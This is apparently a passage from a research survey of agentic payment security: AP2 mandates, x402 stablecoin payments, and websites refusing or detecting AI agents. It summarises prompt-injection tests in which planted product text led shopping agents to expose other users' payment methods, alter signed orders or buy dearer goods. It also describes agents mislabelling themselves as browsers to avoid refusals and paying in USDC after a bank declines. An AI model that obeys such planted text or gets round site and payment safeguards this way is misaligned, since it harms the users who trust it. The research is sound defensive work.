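The documentation defines the price limit in cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. A developer who copied that format could set a limit 100 times too low.

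The refund condition was easier to state in version 0.1. According to AP2, the intent mandate that the user signed before leaving could list refundability as a purchase criterion. In version 0.2, the airline can still include its refund policy in the signed checkout, but no standard limit checks that policy against what the user wanted.

There are two ways around this. If the refundable fare has its own item ID, the user can allow only that ID. This limit is exact, but someone has to know the ID in advance, and an agent that has misread the fare rules may enter the wrong one. Developers can also define a new kind of limit, such as "refundable until". A verifier must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed, so an airline that hasn't adopted the new one would refuse the order or ask the user to return. This is safer than ignoring the limit, but until enough airlines adopt it, the agent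 could rarely book anything alone.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature ties the data to a key, and what follows from that depends on whose key it is:

| Who signs | What the signature proves |
|---|---|
| The user's own credential, from an issuer the airline trusts | Someone approved this mandate using the user's credential |
| The agent's provider | The provider vouches that the user approved it |
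| The agent, while the user is away | The agent that the open mandate names chose this order |

In the last case, an order can be checked against the limits the user signed in the open mandate. No signature shows that these limits match what the user meant, because the agent drafts them and the user may approve them without noticing a mistake. The non-refundable $190 ticket would therefore also pass AP2's checks if the mandates contained only a $200 maximum and a list of airlines.

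*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) suggests that people often approve requests they shouldn't. Participants looked at simulated signing screens for MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, and decided whether to sign. 40% would have signed a phishing request, and the same share would have signed a request for unlimited spending. They rated unlimited spending the riskiest of the eight requests, at 4.33 out of 5, so many of those who would have signed it probably saw some danger. They rated the phishing request 3.10, slightly less risky than an ordinary login. An AP2 screen that showed a flight and a price in plain words might lead to better decisions than a wallet screen, but a missing refund condition would still be easy to overlook.

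### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Verifiable Intent is Mastercard's counterpart to AP2's mandates. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classifies it as an audit tool, which can help settle a dispute but can't prevent the payment. In AP2, by contrast, the credential provider must check the mandate before releasing the token.

For the non-refundable ticket, a record that included the refund condition could help the user show afterwards that the agent bought the wrong fare, but it would prevent the purchase only if someone checked it first. Mastercard's most advanced merchant tests cover rejecting orders outside the user's limits, so a merchant that passes them could also use the record to block such orders. The difference from AP2 therefore depends partly on what merchants do with the record.

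### Replayed mandates

In a replay attack, someone uses a genuine approval a second time. Aviv and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues studied version 0.1 and found that an attacker could reuse a mandate or attach it to another transaction without detection. Replay works whenever the systems that accept the mandate fail to check whether it has been used or which transaction it belongs to. It doesn't depend on how a language model responds, so it has no success rate comparable to that of prompt injection.

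Lan and colleagues proposed checking each mandate at the moment of use with a nonce, a number that is rejected if it is used again. Louck and colleagues report that this check adds about 3.8 milliseconds. The check doesn't address planted text, which Lan and colleagues left outside their design.

In version 0.2, the checkout hash stops an attacker from moving a closed mandate to a different order. The agent's key and the hash of the open mandate stop anyone but the agent from writing a new closed mandate. But the agent might use one open mandate twice. If the user allows two airlines, a manipulated agent could book a $190 flight with each, and each airline would see a valid mandate for one ticket.

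AP2 makes the agent's software mostly responsible for preventing this. The agent must not approve a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, and its language model must not be able to alter these receipts. Ordinary code can enforce the rule by checking each mandate before signing it. This code still runs inside the agent's system, so an airline has to trust the agent's provider.

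The credential provider, the network and the payment processor may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If AP2 required the credential provider to enforce single use, the rule would become an external limit. The provider would record the open mandate as used before releasing a token, and reopen it only if the payment failed.

### Budgets that cover several purchases

Some open mandates are meant for repeated use. AP2 lets the user set a total budget, and the verifier must add up earlier payments before it approves another. Under the rules, the verifier adds the new amount to the total after approval, so two requests that arrive together could both pass and jointly exceed the budget, as in Khan's tests of token budgets.

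The verifier can close this gap by reserving the money before the payment runs. It deducts the amount as part of the first check and returns it if the payment fails. Reserving money is harder if the mandate allows several payment methods, as in one AP2 example that permits both a card and an account on UPI, an Indian payment system. If different providers handle the two, they need either a shared total or separate budgets.

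*Provable Authority* restricts reuse further by requiring a new policy decision for every transaction. Each decision contains the transaction's hash and an expiry time, so an approval for Monday's flight can't pay for Tuesday's. A separate decision lets the agent open a session but can't authorise any payment. Single-transaction decisions don't enforce a budget by themselves, because two of them could rely on the same remaining balance unless the first reserves the amount it approves.

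### Prices and stock that change after approval

A genuine, unused mandate can still be out of date. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) proposes that merchants recheck the price, stock, policies and spending authority immediately before they act. In seven simulated cases, the system allowed an action, then blocked it after one of these facts changed. When Sfiris switched off individual safeguards in five further tests, the expected failure returned each time.

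These were fixed examples with made-up data, so they show that the design can catch a known change, but not how well it would perform in a busy shop. For the flight, the recheck would catch an airline withdrawing its 24-hour refund after the user's approval if the airline had included the refund policy among the facts to compare.

### First tests of prompt injection

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, January 2026) tested whether planted text could mislead an agent in AP2's user-present flow. They built a shopping system on AP2 version 0.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked it for outdoor basketball shoes, and ran each of three conditions ten times.

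Without an attack, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. When a product description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. When a malicious user tried to get other people's data, the agent exposed another account's data in two runs and partly attempted to do so in three more.

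Ten runs of one task are too few to give precise rates, and the 95% confidence interval for the data exposure rate is about 6% to 51%. The first attack also counted as a success once the product reached the top of the list, though a user who read the list could still have picked something else. But the runs do show that planted text can mislead the agent despite AP2's signatures.

### Larger tests on version 0.2

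Louck and colleagues ran Google's sample code for version 0.2 unchanged, with an honest user and a malicious merchant who controlled the product descriptions. They tried three attacks:

| What the planted text achieved | Model | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another user's saved payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 attempts | 79% to 96% |
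| The signed order differed from the product listing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 attempts | 42% to 69% |
| The agent chose a dearer product because of a false claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% of 90 attempts | 63% to 81% |

The first attack exposed labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers. The rates for the first two attacks started at 32% and 14%, and the final rates come from the last of three rounds of rewording. The final rates therefore apply to an attacker who keeps improving the text, which is realistic because a seller can edit a listing at any time.

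The third attack contains no instruction, so a model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages is not protected by that training. The merchant claims, for example, that the cheaper product is discontinued and that a more expensive one replaces it. For the flight, a travel site could falsely claim that a $150 refundable fare has sold out and steer the agent to one at $190. Such a claim might fool a human shopper too, but the tests included no people for comparison.

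This attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 73% across 17 Google models. It was 41% with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested another product. More expensive or more capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the claim in 62% of attempts, compared with 23% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which passed nearly all the dishonest-seller tasks in Agent Money Benchmark. Still, an airline or bank that accepts AP2 mandates can't assume the user has chosen a resistant model.

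The source of the text also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it in, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it fetched the same claim from a web page. It never recommended that product when it fetched an otherwise identical page without the claim. Shopping agents get most of their product information by fetching it, so filtering what the user types gives them little protection.

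### How far the signed limits contain these attacks

AP2's security guidance accepts that an agent may choose badly and relies on the signed limits to bound the damage. In Google's sample code for the user-present flow, the mandates contain no such limits. This complies with the protocol because the user is supposed to inspect the final order, but it leaves the user as the only check on the agent's choice.

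Google's sample agent for the user-absent flow does set a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees. Louck and colleagues took successful attacks from tests of 27 models and calculated what these two limits would have done:

| Result of the attack | Cases | Would the limits have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker's account | 634 | Yes, all of them, through the payee list |
| Charge of $401.35 for a $349 product | 534 | Yes, all of them, if the maximum was $349 |
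| Unrequested extra item with no change in the total | 597 | No |
| Switch to a dearer product | 567 | All of them with a tight maximum, but not with a generous budget |

This is good evidence that external limits can hold even after an attacker has misled the model. But the protection depends heavily on setting the maximum close to the right price, which is hard to do before the agent has found the product. The researchers applied the limits to recorded results and left a live test of the false-claim attack on this agent for later work.

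They also propose an addition to AP2 called A-VIP, with a different defence for each attack:

| Attack | Defence | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up another user's payment methods | The credential provider identifies the user from the login session, so the agent can't name another account | Blocked |
| Changing the order | Software compares every item, price and payee with a saved copy of the listing | Blocked all seven kinds of forged order, with no false alarms |
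| Steering the agent to a dearer product | The user must confirm if a cheaper product also meets the request | Flagged all 68 successful attacks, but leaves the decision to the user |

An ordinary access check at the credential provider would also stop the first attack. A-VIP goes further by tying the resulting token to one order and one merchant. The comparison with the listing is useful because it doesn't depend on judging the text, and rewording can't get around it. A secondary scanner that does assess text was much weaker. Attackers who could see its results and try again got 79% of their order-changing instructions past it.

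The confirmation rule can trigger unnecessary prompts for people who want the more expensive product. In 24 legitimate requests for such products, it did so in all 16 that stated no budget and in none of the eight that did. Louck and colleagues argue that a stated budget removes the extra prompts without reducing protection. However, the rule treats a budget as approval for any price below it. A user with a $200 limit would get no warning if a false claim moved the agent from a $150 fare to a $190 one. The rule would also miss a non-refundable ticket sold at the same price as the refundable one.

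### Forty-eight threats to version 0.2

In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues divided an AP2 purchase into five phases, considered five ways of building the system, and listed 48 threats. They built their own testbed because no complete public deployment existed.

A separate threat-modelling tool, run on each of the five designs to check the list, produced 124 threats. All of them matched entries already on the list, but they covered only 32 of the 48 entries. This suggests the list is fairly complete, although the tool worked from the same description of the protocol.

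The researchers scored each threat from 0 to 10 and rated eight of them high, meaning 7 or above in at least one design. Five demonstrations on the testbed covered all eight:

| What the attacker achieved | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| Permission to charge $80 for a camera when the user's limit was $50 | The trusted surface shows the exact maximum, rejects one above the user's limit and points out a missing payee restriction |
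| A competing shop used payment functions reserved for another role | Tie each software tool to one server, and require a signature showing the caller's role |
| A shop obtained a payment token belonging to a rival's customer | Record which shop each token belongs to and check who is asking |
| A purchase fell back to version 0.1 and lost the newer replay defences | Require an exact match for the protocol's address and refuse older versions |
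| A payment with a stolen card skipped the extra identity check | Accept risk information only if an authorised source has signed it |

The demonstrations show that these attacks can work, but not how often. Several also need a particular weakness, such as a credential provider that serves many shops without separating their records. The last two attacks apply even to the simplest design.

The camera case resembles the $200 flight. The merchant's terms led the agent to draft an open mandate with an $80 maximum, and the user approved it as room for extra charges at checkout. The merchant then charged $80 for the same camera, which was within the signed limit. The proposed defence works only if the trusted surface gets the $50 limit from someone other than the agent. The simplest way would be for the user to enter it there.

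The ratings depend heavily on the scoring method. Each score averages a conventional severity score with a score for agent-specific features, such as autonomy and the use of tools, and multiplies the result by 0.97. Replay scored 8.9 for conventional severity but only 4 for agent features, so its final score was a medium 6.3. It rose to 6.7 in a design where several agents could use the same authorisation at once. Eight independent raters placed threats in the same band as the original ratings in 111 of 120 cases, but they used the same formula. The eight threats rated high may therefore not be the only severe ones, which matters to a business deciding what to fix first.

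Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that checks AP2 systems for these threats. With all its features on, it found every threat planted in one design but only one of the two planted in another. Passing such a scan is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

### What version 0.2 repaired

Version 0.2 made the most progress on what happens after signing. The problems that remain mostly arise earlier, while the agent is reading pages and drafting mandates, or come from checks that AP2 leaves optional:

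| Failure | In version 0.2 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attaches an approval to a different order | Repaired, if the verifiers check the hashes | Refusal to fall back to version 0.1 |
| An agent uses a one-time open mandate twice | Partly repaired, through rules for the agent | Compulsory single-use checks by the payment companies |
| Simultaneous payments exceed a budget | The verifier must keep a running total | A requirement to reserve the money first |
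| Planted text changes the agent's choice | Limits can cap the loss when the user is away | A way to detect a bad choice within the limits |
| An agent looks up another user's payment methods | Not repaired in the sample code | An account check at the credential provider |

Louck and colleagues reported the last problem to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer. The attack still worked on the sample code when they wrote their paper in September 2026. An access check should be fairly easy to add because the credential provider knows who has logged in. Planted text is harder to deal with because even a perfect check of the mandates can't show the airline that the agent rejected a better fare because of a false claim.

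## Stablecoin payments: what the contract enforces

In AP2, a credential provider compares the payment with the limits in the user's signed mandate before it releases a token. An agent that pays in stablecoins may not need a credential provider or an issuer. A token contract, a blockchain program that records who owns which coins, moves the money if the payer's signature is valid. The contract does not receive the mandate, so it cannot check the payment against the user's limits.

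The most widely used protocol for these payments is x402. According to Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company where it started, x402 moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in April 2026. Almost all the money that moves through it is USDC, which the company Circle issues.

### From the price quote to the blockchain

The protocol takes its name from 402, a web status code meaning "Payment Required" that had gone largely unused. Suppose an airline sold its $190 refundable ticket this way. Based on x402's *Facilitator*, part of the protocol's documentation, the purchase would go as follows:

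1. The agent requests the ticket from the airline's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: $190 in USDC, the airline's blockchain address and a time limit.
3. The agent's wallet, the software that holds the user's secret key, signs a payment on these terms.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
5. The server checks the payment or asks a facilitator to do so. A facilitator is a service that checks signed payments and submits them to the blockchain.
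6. If the payment is valid, the server prepares the ticket.
7. The facilitator submits the payment to the token contract, pays the network's fee and waits for confirmation.
8. The server sends the agent the ticket and a receipt.

The facilitator never holds the money, and sellers can do the facilitator's job themselves. Coinbase runs the largest facilitator and charges $0.001 per transaction after the first 1,000 each month.

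Checking the payment (step 5) and submitting it (step 7) are separate steps. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of x402, links this separation to the protocol's claimed speed and to several classes of bugs. Between the two steps, the payment is a signed message that the agent, the server and the facilitator have all handled, and any of them could leak or misuse it.

### What the wallet signs

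The signature follows the draft standard *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020). It covers the payer, the payee, the amount, a start time, an end time and a nonce to prevent replay. It also covers the blockchain and the token contract, so nobody can reuse it on another network.

The contract checks that the time is within the window, that the payer hasn't used this nonce before and that the signature matches. It then moves the money if the payer has enough. It doesn't check the user's $200 limit, the refund terms or what the payment is for.

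The standard has a transfer version, which anyone can submit, and a receive version, which only the payee can submit. Kim and colleagues advise other contracts to use the receive version, because an attacker who sees a transfer signature can submit it first. The main x402 payment scheme nevertheless requires the transfer version, which lets an outside facilitator submit payments for the seller.

### The authority gap

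You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, give a name to the difference between what the user allowed and what the signature makes possible:

authority gap = outcomes the signature permits − outcomes the mandate allows

The minus sign means removing one set from another. If nothing remains, the signature enforces the mandate exactly.

Suppose the airline sells a refundable and a non-refundable ticket for $190 each. The user's mandate is to pay for the refundable one by 10:05 through a particular facilitator.

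| Term | In the mandate | Does the usual x402 signature enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | This airline | Yes |
| Amount | Exactly $190, once | Yes |
| Expiry | 10:05 | Yes |
| Order | The refundable ticket | No |
| Submitter | The chosen facilitator | No |

The chosen facilitator or someone else could submit the payment, and the airline could credit it to either ticket. Together with no payment, that makes five possible outcomes. The signature permits all five, but the mandate allows only no payment or a payment for the refundable ticket through the chosen facilitator. The authority gap consists of the three outcomes that the signature permits and the mandate does not.

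A stranger who gets hold of the signature can't redirect the $190 to another account or increase the amount, because either change would invalidate the signature. However, the stranger can submit the payment before the facilitator does. The airline gets its money, but the facilitator's attempt fails because the nonce has been used. The airline may conclude that the payment failed and refuse to issue the ticket.

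The holder can also wait until just before 10:05, or present a payment for one order as if it were for another at the same price. An airline can prevent this last problem by recording which nonce came with which order, but the contract doesn't require it to.

### Tests on copies of the contracts

You et al. defined nine kinds of violation. Five correspond to the terms in the table, and the other four are payments on the wrong blockchain, further withdrawals after the purchase, payments after the user cancels, and totals above the agreed amount. They predicted which violations each of 12 payment methods should prevent, then tested the predictions on local copies of contract code from Base, a blockchain network developed by Coinbase.

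Each test used 300 randomly generated mandates for up to $1,000. All 31,800 attempted violations had the predicted result. The usual x402 signature always stopped seven of the nine kinds of violation but never stopped the other two, a different submitter and a different order.

All 300 trials in each set gave the same result, so the trials amount to 106 separate checks of how the code behaves and don't measure how often attacks happen. The same researchers wrote the predictions, the attacks and the scoring program. A method that passed one scripted attack could still fail against another of the same kind, so the researchers' reasoning from the contracts' rules is stronger evidence for the methods that passed.

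Older ways of paying with tokens protect the user less than x402 does. One is the allowance, which lets another account withdraw coins from the user's wallet. An unlimited allowance failed to stop six kinds of violation, including payment to the wrong account and further withdrawals 30 days after the mandate expired.

### Payments on Base

To find out which method people use, You and colleagues sampled 26,653 signed USDC payments on Base from 60 short periods between May and November 2026. Of these, 98.7% used a method open to anyone holding the signature. Registered x402 facilitators submitted 97.8% of the payments whose details the researchers could decode, and Coinbase's facilitator submitted 92.5% of that group.

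This measures only exposure, and the researchers did not observe anyone submitting someone else's payment or claiming it for the wrong order. Half the decoded payments had less than about five minutes left before they expired, which limited the opportunity to do either, but 0.6% had more than 30 days.

Mix-ups between orders may be a more practical concern. For 40.1% of payments in a smaller sample, another payment at around the same time had the same payer, payee and amount, and an overlapping validity period. A seller that checked only the payee and amount could not have told the two apart. According to You et al., *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* found this kind of checking in most x402 deployments.

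### Two repairs and their cost

A wallet can tie a payment to an order by replacing the random nonce with a hash of the mandate's terms. The airline computes a hash from its own quote and rejects the payment if the two hashes differ. As long as the airline makes this check, a payment for the refundable ticket can't count towards the non-refundable one. The change used no extra gas, the unit in which the network measures and charges for computation.

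Restricting who can submit the payment is harder. The receive version lets only the payee submit it, but an ordinary merchant account can't take part in a transaction that the facilitator starts. If the signature names the facilitator as payee, the facilitator gets the money. You et al. prove that using the receive version with a facilitator requires another contract as the recipient.

This contract checks that the right facilitator is calling it, that the mandate hasn't expired and that the terms match the hash. It then collects the payment and forwards it to the merchant in the same transaction, so no money moves if any step fails.

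Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol already works this way. It can also hold money in escrow, meaning that the contract keeps it until the merchant fulfils the order, and it supports refunds. You and colleagues built a simpler version, Mandatelock, for immediate payments only. The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of 300:

| Payment method | Paid the wrong account | Paid after expiry | Someone else submitted it | Counted for another order |
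|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited allowance | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Usual x402 signature | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| x402 signature with order hash | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Commerce Payments Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandatelock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a further test, Mandatelock rejected all 10,800 payments in which the researchers had changed one term of the mandate.

At November 2026 prices, the network fee was $0.00072 for an ordinary x402 payment, $0.00090 with Mandatelock and $0.00138 with Coinbase's protocol. The difference is trivial on a $190 ticket, but on the median sampled payment of $0.0055, the fee rises from 13% of the payment to 16% with Mandatelock and 25% with Coinbase's protocol. Cost may be one reason Coinbase's protocol accounted for only 0.5% of sampled payments, although sellers of cheap data also have little need for escrow.

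The receiving contract also makes a payment harder for a person to check. In a test by You and colleagues with the MetaMask wallet, the approval screen showed the contract's address instead of the merchant's. A wallet could fix this by checking the mandate against the hash and displaying the merchant and order.

Both repairs depend on trustworthy software to turn the mandate into a signature, and neither helps if planted text has already led the agent to choose the wrong ticket.

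### How many of these payments are real purchases?

Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted about 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base by the end of September 2026 (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). The blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs found 198.9 million across Base, Solana and Polygon, worth about $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average (Hodge, 2026, *Who’s Actually Paying?*).

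These counts are easy to inflate because the facilitator pays the network fee, so a person can move money between their own wallets thousands of times at almost no cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million. It classified 21.2% as fictitious, meaning the payer paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked wallets.

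Some of the linked wallets may belong to a legitimate platform that holds money for its customers, so some of those payments may be genuine. Ling and colleagues found that only $187,861 reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue, and that at most $20.3 million could have been independent trade. When they contacted the 910 websites in the catalogue that advertised payment on Base, only 474 still responded with a request for payment.

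A purchase by an ordinary script leaves the same record as one by an AI agent. Hodge removed payments that did not look like commerce, which left $25.6 million. He estimated that agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of this by value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge classified a wallet as a script if it always paid the same price, so the estimate may miss agents that use a single service.

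The 98.7% figure from You and colleagues therefore describes how x402 payments work technically, including many that may not be purchases. It is good evidence that a real agent using x402 would probably sign a payment that anyone could submit, but not that millions of shoppers are exposed.

### Who can still stop a payment

The user's limits have to apply before the wallet signs. Coinbase's software for buyers can cap each payment and the total over a rolling period, and restrict which payees the agent may pay. It reserves the money before the payment goes out, and keeps it reserved if the result is unclear. This prevents two simultaneous payments from using the same remaining budget, a problem that AP2's rules don't solve.

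The buyer's own program enforces these caps, and the agent may be able to edit that program. In Coinbase's hosted wallets, the agent can't raise its limits, add funds or send money to arbitrary addresses. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* adds that the secret keys stay in the company's systems and are never exposed to the language model.

Circle offers spending caps per transaction, day, week and month, and emails a code to confirm any change. This protection would be much weaker if the agent could read that inbox. Fireblocks, which provides wallets for businesses, states that its x402 agent has no spending limit in its own code. Fireblocks' policy rules enforce the limits instead, and the agent cannot spend more than the wallet holds.

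The balance is the simplest external limit, because the token contract can't move coins that the payer doesn't have. If the user puts $200 in a wallet for the flight, the agent can't spend $240 from it, even if planted text misleads the agent. Like any cap, this works only if the agent has no other way to pay.

Facilitators can refuse payments too. Coinbase checks the payer and the recipient against sanctions lists and for other signs of risk, both when it verifies a payment and when it settles it. But anyone can run a facilitator, and any holder of an ordinary x402 signature can submit it. If Coinbase declines a payment, the seller could therefore take it to another facilitator or submit it directly. Coinbase's refusals still matter in practice because it handles most payments.

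Mandatelock would make a facilitator's refusal more effective, because only the facilitator named in the mandate could submit the payment. You et al. treat this as a risk because the facilitator could refuse a legitimate purchase, though it couldn't take the money.

The token's administrator has broader power. You et al. note that it could blacklist a receiving contract, which would stop every payment through that contract, and that USDC's code can be upgraded. Circle's decisions as USDC's issuer affect nearly all of x402's payments by value, 99.6% of which move in USDC. But blocking an address stops all of its USDC transfers, not just one purchase.

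### Paying without a bank's consent

The main argument for stablecoins is that they make tiny payments possible. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the minimum fee for a card payment at about $0.30, which is more than 50 times the median payment in You and colleagues' sample. Card companies see the same opportunity. Visa contributed to the Machine Payments Protocol, an x402 rival built by Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. The protocol handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

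Stablecoins also give agents access to payments when banks and card networks won't. A small developer whose agent isn't in a card network's registry can still fund a wallet and buy from any seller that accepts x402. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and the payment isn't subject to chargebacks.

The main drawback for the buyer is the lack of chargebacks. According to Coinbase's guidance, ordinary x402 payments are irreversible, which "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay". If the agent buys the non-refundable ticket by mistake, the user can ask the airline for a refund, but there is no card issuer to overrule a refusal. Hodge points out that controls such as holds and review queues don't fit into the process because no person approves the payment.

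The contract doesn't protect against an agent's poor judgement either. In Agent Money Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid a repeat charge. A nonce can't prevent this, because the agent signs each new payment with a new nonce. Coinbase warns that an agent may also pay twice by accident if it creates a second payment while the first is still pending.

Escrow restores some protection. Coinbase offers payment sessions in which an x402 agent authorises a payment and the merchant collects it after fulfilling the order. The merchant can also cancel the payment or refund it later. This helps when the merchant is honest and something goes wrong, but it is weaker than a card dispute because the merchant decides whether to refund the money.

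The trade-off depends largely on the size of the purchase. Few people would dispute a payment of half a cent, and a small balance limits the total loss from thousands of them. Of the x402 payments that You and colleagues decoded, 99.0% were for less than a dollar. For a $190 ticket, the right to dispute the charge is worth far more than any saving on network fees. However, an agent with both a card and a well-funded wallet could respond to a bank's refusal by paying in USDC. A user can prevent this for large purchases by keeping only a small balance in the agent's wallet.

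## Measurements of the web: how often sites refuse agents

An agent that can pay without a bank's consent still has to load the seller's pages. About one in five popular websites serve a page to an ordinary browser but refuse it to a program that identifies itself as ChatGPT. The rate is higher for retail and travel sites.

### Comparing an agent with a browser

Every program that requests a web page can send a label that identifies it, called the User-Agent string. The tool that ChatGPT uses to open pages for its users sends the label ChatGPT-User. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) built a system called PARALLAX to measure this label's effect. It requests the same page under different labels while keeping the software and network connection the same.

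One request per label isn't enough to detect special treatment, because headlines, adverts and timestamps change between visits. In comparisons of single fetches, a repeat visit under Chrome's own label looked different on 7.2% of sites. The AI labels produced differences on 7.7% to 8.9% of sites, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary change.

PARALLAX fetches each page three times as Chrome: before it tries the other labels, after it has tried them, and at a random point in between. The first and last fetches show how much the page changes by itself, and the middle fetch tests for false alarms. This reduced the false alarm rate to 0.9%. PARALLAX counts a refusal only if all three Chrome fetches succeed.

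In October 2026 the researchers ran it from a university network on a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains. They excluded domains that serve no ordinary web page, domains that refused Chrome too, and duplicate country versions of the same site, which left 4,705 sites. ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of them, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%.

| Label sent with the request | Sites that refused | Sites that altered the page |
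|---|---|---|
| Chrome again, as a control | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data | 26.2% | 4.3% |

The Firefox result shows that an unfamiliar label alone rarely causes a refusal. Identifying as a bot accounts for about a quarter of the refusals that AI agents receive, and the rest depend on the specific name. But sites refused requests falsely labelled Googlebot as often as those falsely labelled ChatGPT-User, so most sites don't seem to be singling out AI.

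These rates apply only to popular sites visited from one network. In a sample of homepages, 16.0% of sites refused ChatGPT-User when it used a home connection, and 11.9% refused it from an Australian data centre. Among less popular sites, ranked from 10,000 to one million, the refusal rate for the three AI fetchers was only 7.8% to 10.9%.

A refusal can change what the user learns. In one test, six language models answered questions about 38 refused pages using only the block page. The share of answers with materially different information was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than between two ordinary visits to the same page. An agent that can't read one airline's fares might recommend a more expensive flight from another airline without mentioning that it couldn't read them.

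Altered pages were rarer and mostly harmless, such as simpler versions for any visitor that isn't a browser. In the clearest case of different content, a major news publisher showed AI agents text sponsored by a bank but did not show it to browsers or Googlebot. PARALLAX compares text and is weakest at detecting small changes, so it provides little evidence on whether shops quote agents different prices.

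### Refusals that no policy mentions

A developer can't reliably predict these refusals by reading a site's robots.txt file. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals of AI fetchers came from sites whose file did not forbid the fetcher, and that 62% of the sites whose file forbade a fetcher served it anyway.

Many refusals come from content delivery networks. Cloudflare and Akamai, two of the largest, handle traffic for 49% of the sites PARALLAX measured but account for 75% of the refusals. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9% refused the unknown bot, which suggests rules that block particular bots by name. Of those behind Akamai, 45% refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the unknown bot, which looks more like a general defence against automation.

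In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) found a similar dependence on the provider without using any AI labels. They visited the top 10,000 sites from a German data centre with automated versions of Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. Chromium without a window was blocked on 15% of sites, compared with about 7% for the other three set-ups. At least one set-up was blocked on 37% of the sites behind Cloudflare and 26% of those behind Akamai. A site's popularity made almost no difference.

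The researchers attributed the block to bot detection at 82% of the blocked sites. The other blocks may have had different causes, such as regional restrictions. They also found that 46% of the sites they could examine checked for signs of browser automation, a far larger share than blocked visitors. Sites could therefore start refusing more automated visitors without installing anything new.

A merchant may not know how many agents its provider turns away, and an agent's user may see only that the airline's page failed to load. In August, Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) introduced a tool that automatically updates a site's robots.txt to match the site's settings for AI traffic. The tool should make refusals easier to predict on sites that use it, though the 88% figure comes from two months after its release.

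### The cost of an honest label

PARALLAX's requests were only labelled as coming from ChatGPT or Claude. Sites can check such a label because the large AI companies publish the network addresses their fetchers use. To see how sites treat a genuine agent, the researchers used Anthropic's own fetcher to request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it.

The genuine fetcher received 77% of them. Sites blocked it on 2%, and the fetcher itself declined another 14% because of robots.txt or an opt-out. Most of the refusals were therefore responses to an unproven claim to be Claude rather than attempts to block Claude itself. The 21% refusal rate for ChatGPT-User probably also overstates how often sites refuse OpenAI's real fetcher, but the study tested only Anthropic's.

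An agent that can't prove its identity is refused less often if it doesn't declare one. When a program that had used AI labels identified itself as Chrome instead, 61% of its refusals disappeared on the university network and 69% on a home connection. A full browser also lost access to 19.3% of the sites that had served it before when it changed only its label to ChatGPT-User.

This penalty falls mainly on small developers and people who run open-source agents, because they have no published addresses for a site to check. It also gives them a reason to stop declaring their agents. An airline that refuses declared agents but admits undeclared ones learns less about who is booking and loses the chance to ask for the user's limits.

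Chen and colleagues argue that the remedy is to make agents' identities easier to prove, rather than to have agents pose as browsers. Signed requests, such as those in Web Bot Auth, would let an operator of any size prove its identity without owning a range of IP addresses. Nobody has yet repeated the PARALLAX comparison with signed requests, so we don't know how many of the refusals signing would prevent.

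### Recognising agents that do not declare themselves

Many shopping agents control an ordinary browser, sometimes on the user's own computer, and send the same label as a person would. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested in *FP-Agent* whether a website could still recognise such agents. They built a site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, then recorded seven agents and 56 students using it. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

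Some of the agents shared browser details such as screen size and installed fonts, so these details were not enough to identify every agent. A classifier trained on behaviour worked much better, and almost never confused agents with people or with each other. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to each button, and their typing and scrolling also differed from people's.

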